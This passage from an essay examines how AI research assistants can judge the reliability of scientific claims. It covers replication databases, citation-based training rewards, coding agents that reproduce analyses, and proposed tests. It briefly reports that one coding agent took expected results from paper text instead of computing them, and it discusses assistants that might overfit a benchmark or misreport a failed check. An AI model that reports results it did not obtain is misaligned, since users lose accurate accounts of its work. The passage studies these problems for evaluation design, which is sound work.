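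FLoRA also misses a lot. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* says the library is neither representative nor comprehensive. The library leaves out studies not labeled as replications in their title or abstract, and its coverage of fields and languages depends on where volunteers have worked.

The lack of a recorded replication attempt is not evidence that a claim is unreliable. Millions of new publications appear each year and the library holds a few thousand findings, so nearly every claim will have no record, true or not. Suppose 1% of reliable claims and 2% of unreliable ones have a recorded replication attempt. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being reliable and turns out to have no record, its chance only rises to 50.3%. An assistant should say "I found no attempt to replicate this" rather than "This finding has not been replicated", which can also mean that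 someone tried and failed.

### An order for the checks

The proposed procedure below starts with the checks that can overturn a claim, then moves to those that can only shift an estimate slightly.

1. **Identify the claim.** Find the paper that first reported it and write the claim as one sentence. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, used rules worth copying: the sentence must make sense on its own, state one relationship with a direction, and match a result that the paper tested. "Walking is good for the brain" fails. "Students who walk for ten minutes recall more words than students who sit" passes.
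2. **Check for retraction and correction.** Look up the DOI in the Retraction Watch data and open the publisher's page. If there is a notice, read the reason. If the claim comes from a review, check the studies behind the result as well.
3. **Search for replications and meta-analyses.** Query FLoRA, then search the wider literature, because FLoRA is incomplete. Record the size and the effect of each study found.
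4. **Examine the study's own evidence.** Look for the exact p-value, the sample size, the design, and whether the claim is a simple effect or an interaction.
5. **Only then consider citations, venue and date.** Among established journals, citations and prestige should move the estimate by a few points at most. Mass retractions at the journal are a much better reason for doubt. The date shows how long critics have had to respond.

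For the invented walking study, the assistant finds nothing in the second step and finds the 2022 replication with 1,000 students in the third. It should then take its estimate of 0.6 words mainly from the replication, giving little weight to the original p-value and none to the original paper's 900 citations.

A developer could enforce the order by hiding citation counts and journal names until the last step, since models can be swayed by prestige even when told to ignore it. For a list of 50 papers, software can look up every DOI, and the assistant can save the slower work for claims the answer depends on.

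### Four possible training targets

The assistant will find no replication for most claims it looks up, so it still has to judge the original study. To train that judgement, a developer needs examples with a right answer, or at least a score.

| Target | Supply | What the model learns to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation counts | Millions of papers | Which papers attract attention | Almost no link with replication |
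| Expert ratings | Thousands of claims | What experts find credible | Copies the experts' mistakes |
| Replication outcomes | A few hundred from organised projects | Which claims hold up on new data | Few, noisy and mostly from social science |
| Agreement with systematic reviews | Thousands of reviews | How reviewers weigh conflicting studies | Mostly medical, and some reviews include retracted trials |

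Citation counts are the easiest measure to collect, and two projects from 2026 used them as a reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates, then predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

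Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25%. The trained model also got better at picking which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher and which of two papers had received more attention online.

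Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. That ability is useful for choosing a research topic, but it differs from the ability to judge whether a result is true. Because citations barely predict replication, even a model that predicted citations perfectly would do little better than chance at picking which of two findings will replicate. Suppose two papers on walking and memory appear in the same month. One tests 80 students, reports that walkers remember 1.5 more words, and collects 900 citations. The other tests 1,000 students, reports a difference of 0.6 words, and collects 30 citations. A reward based on citations would teach the model to prefer the first paper, despite its much smaller sample.

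The improvement at predicting online attention is another reason for caution, because papers with more media coverage had lower estimated chances of replicating in the large text-based study of psychology papers described earlier.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Tong's reward is sensitive to surface features, such as how an abstract phrases its results or how popular the topic is. They sorted computer science papers into five levels by citations per year, then trained a model to predict the level from a research goal and an idea for reaching it. The model chose the right level for 48% of papers, compared with 28% for GPT-5. When they used their model as a reward to train an idea generator, the share of ideas that their evaluation counted as impactful rose from 31% to 52%.

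Kale and colleagues removed the empirical results from each description to keep the focus on ideas. That suits their purpose, but a model can't learn to weigh evidence from descriptions that leave it out. Neither team proposed its reward as a way to rank findings by reliability, but another developer might mistakenly reuse one for that, because a model that picks the "better" paper sounds like what a research assistant needs.

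### Rewards for citing well

Some rewards depend on the references in an answer instead of the papers' citation counts. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model to search for the paper that a human author had cited at a given point, and rewarded it only when it found that paper. People's citations are less skewed towards famous papers than models' citations are, so this might reduce the bias. But the model would also learn people's bad habits, including citing failed and retracted work without a warning.

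The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) depends on whether the cited text supports the sentence that cites it. A second model gives full support 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. This is a good way to discourage invented or distorted references, but it can't discourage false findings, because "walkers recalled 1.5 more words" would earn 1 point if it cited the original walking paper.

### The limits of replication outcomes

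Replication outcomes come closest to what an assistant should predict, but there are too few of them. The models described earlier were trained on about 400 results, mostly from psychology. If a developer sets aside 80 of those for testing, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the developer couldn't tell a useful improvement from luck. FLoRA has more cases, but volunteers and researchers didn't choose them at random, and each replication team decided for itself what counted as success.

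The labels are also noisy, because a replication can by chance miss a real effect that is smaller than first reported. A model with enough capacity can memorise these errors as if they were patterns.

Base rates also shift between samples, which hurt the entrants in the Predicting Replicability Challenge. A simple correction exists if the assistant knows the new base rate:

New odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

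Suppose a model trained on claims that replicated 55% of the time gives a new claim a 70% chance of replicating. If the claim comes from a field where only 40% replicate, correcting for the lower base rate reduces the odds from 2.33 to 1.27, and the chance to 56%. This correction assumes that signals such as sample size relate to replication in the same way in both fields. The model should look up the base rate, since each new replication project can change it.

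One reasonable proposal is to use each training target for what it does well. Rewarding supported sentences can teach a model to report accurately. Systematic reviews can teach it to weigh studies, particularly if the reward covers the reviewers' ratings of each study's weaknesses as well as the final conclusion, which a model could guess or remember. Developers should first remove reviews that include retracted trials. Replication outcomes are scarce, so most should be kept for testing and calibration. Expert ratings can fill gaps, but relying on them is risky. SCORE's automated systems learned to imitate forecasts and still failed to predict replications. A reward for reliability should not use citation counts.

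### Testing a claim instead of trusting it

An assistant can sometimes check the result itself, which used to be too expensive to do routinely. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each automated run at $5 and ran each study five times, so checking a study cost at most $25 in model fees.

Coding agents can now rerun most well-documented analyses. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 results from 54 papers, giving them the papers' data and code. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78% of papers, and Codex for 36%. These rates measure the agents' performance, not how reproducible the literature is, because the researchers kept only results that they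 could reproduce themselves, plus ten tasks with missing data or code.

On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code correctly reported every time that it couldn't reproduce the result when it didn't have the published paper. Its success rate fell to 63% when it had the paper, because it tended to take the expected number from the text. An agent checking a paper should therefore not see the reported result until it has tried to reproduce it.

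Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a harder task. It had to write its own analysis for each of 180 SCORE studies, using the paper and the data but not the original code. It produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of these and came within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d) in 24%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 gave similar results.

In 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, Claude reached the original conclusion in 95%, compared with 83% for the humans. This doesn't make Claude the better analyst, because it may have followed the original paper more closely than an independent analyst would. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. Following the original that closely would be a weakness in a robustness check. However, Claude's results were nearly as close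 to the original when it saw only the abstract, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying the methods section.

Neither experiment shows whether a finding would hold up on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with 39 SCORE claims that human teams had already tested on new data, 20 of which met the criteria for replication. An agent has to extract the details of the study, search for new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim replicated. The researchers scored 3,128 steps. They supplied the new data for the analysis so that a failed search didn't ruin the later stages.

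| Model | Agreed with the human verdict | Found at least one needed data source | Found all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 63% | 16% |
| o3 | 67% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 58% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 58% | 16% |

Always answering "replicated" would have agreed with the human verdict 51% of the time. GPT-5 did clearly better, but with 39 claims its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. It also had the replication data, so it wasn't forecasting, and it still reached a different verdict in nearly a quarter of cases. Finding data was the weakest stage. The search covered only the 19 observational studies, and GPT-5 found every source it needed for three of them.

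Newer models have replaced all four and would probably do better. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), ReplicatorBench is now part of a public leaderboard at Princeton, and a similar benchmark for robustness is in development.

An assistant should test a claim when the data are available and the answer matters enough to justify the effort. Most papers fail the first condition, since SCORE's researchers could obtain the data for only 24%. Claims based on public surveys or economic records are the best candidates for a true replication, because a newer wave of data may already exist. The walking study is a poor candidate, because an agent could rerun the psychologist's spreadsheet but would need human participants to replicate the experiment.

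### How to evaluate an assistant

The tests below are proposals, though each draws on a problem that researchers have already found.

To test whether citation counts sway an assistant, a developer writes 200 abstracts of invented studies, so that the assistant can't recall a real outcome. The developer shows each abstract twice, once with 12 citations and once with 1,200, and the assistant states the probability that the claim would replicate. The average difference between the two probabilities should be close to zero, while changing only the sample size, as in the test suggested earlier, should make a large difference. If the test shows two papers side by side, it should use both orders. When no label marked the correct passage, the four larger models Gracia tested picked whichever came second 82% to 95% of the time.

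The developer should test the assistant with lookup off and with lookup on. With lookup off, the assistant forecasts the results of replications published after its training data ended, which tests its judgement. With lookup on, it answers questions about real papers, covering obscure retractions, corrections, failed and successful replications, and claims that nobody has retested. In some of these trials, the developer should disconnect a database without warning. The assistant should then say that it couldn't complete the check, not that the paper has no known problems.

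A test should penalize both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt. If it penalized only misplaced trust, an assistant could avoid every penalty by doubting everything. For example, a test might contain 50 claims that large replications have confirmed and 50 that they have contradicted. An assistant would lose 2 points for stating a contradicted claim as fact and 1 point for casting doubt on a confirmed one.

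| Assistant | Contradicted claims trusted | Confirmed claims doubted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Doubts everything | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Judges 80% of each correctly | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Without the penalty for needless doubt, the second assistant would have a perfect score. The 2-to-1 ratio is only an example. A tool for doctors might need a different ratio than a tool for students choosing essay topics. Developers should publish both error counts as well as the total, so users can apply their own weights.

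The test cases also need replacing regularly. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that once journals use automated checks, authors may write papers to pass them without improving the research. Developers could similarly train an assistant on the claims in a fixed benchmark until its score no longer reflects how it handles new claims.
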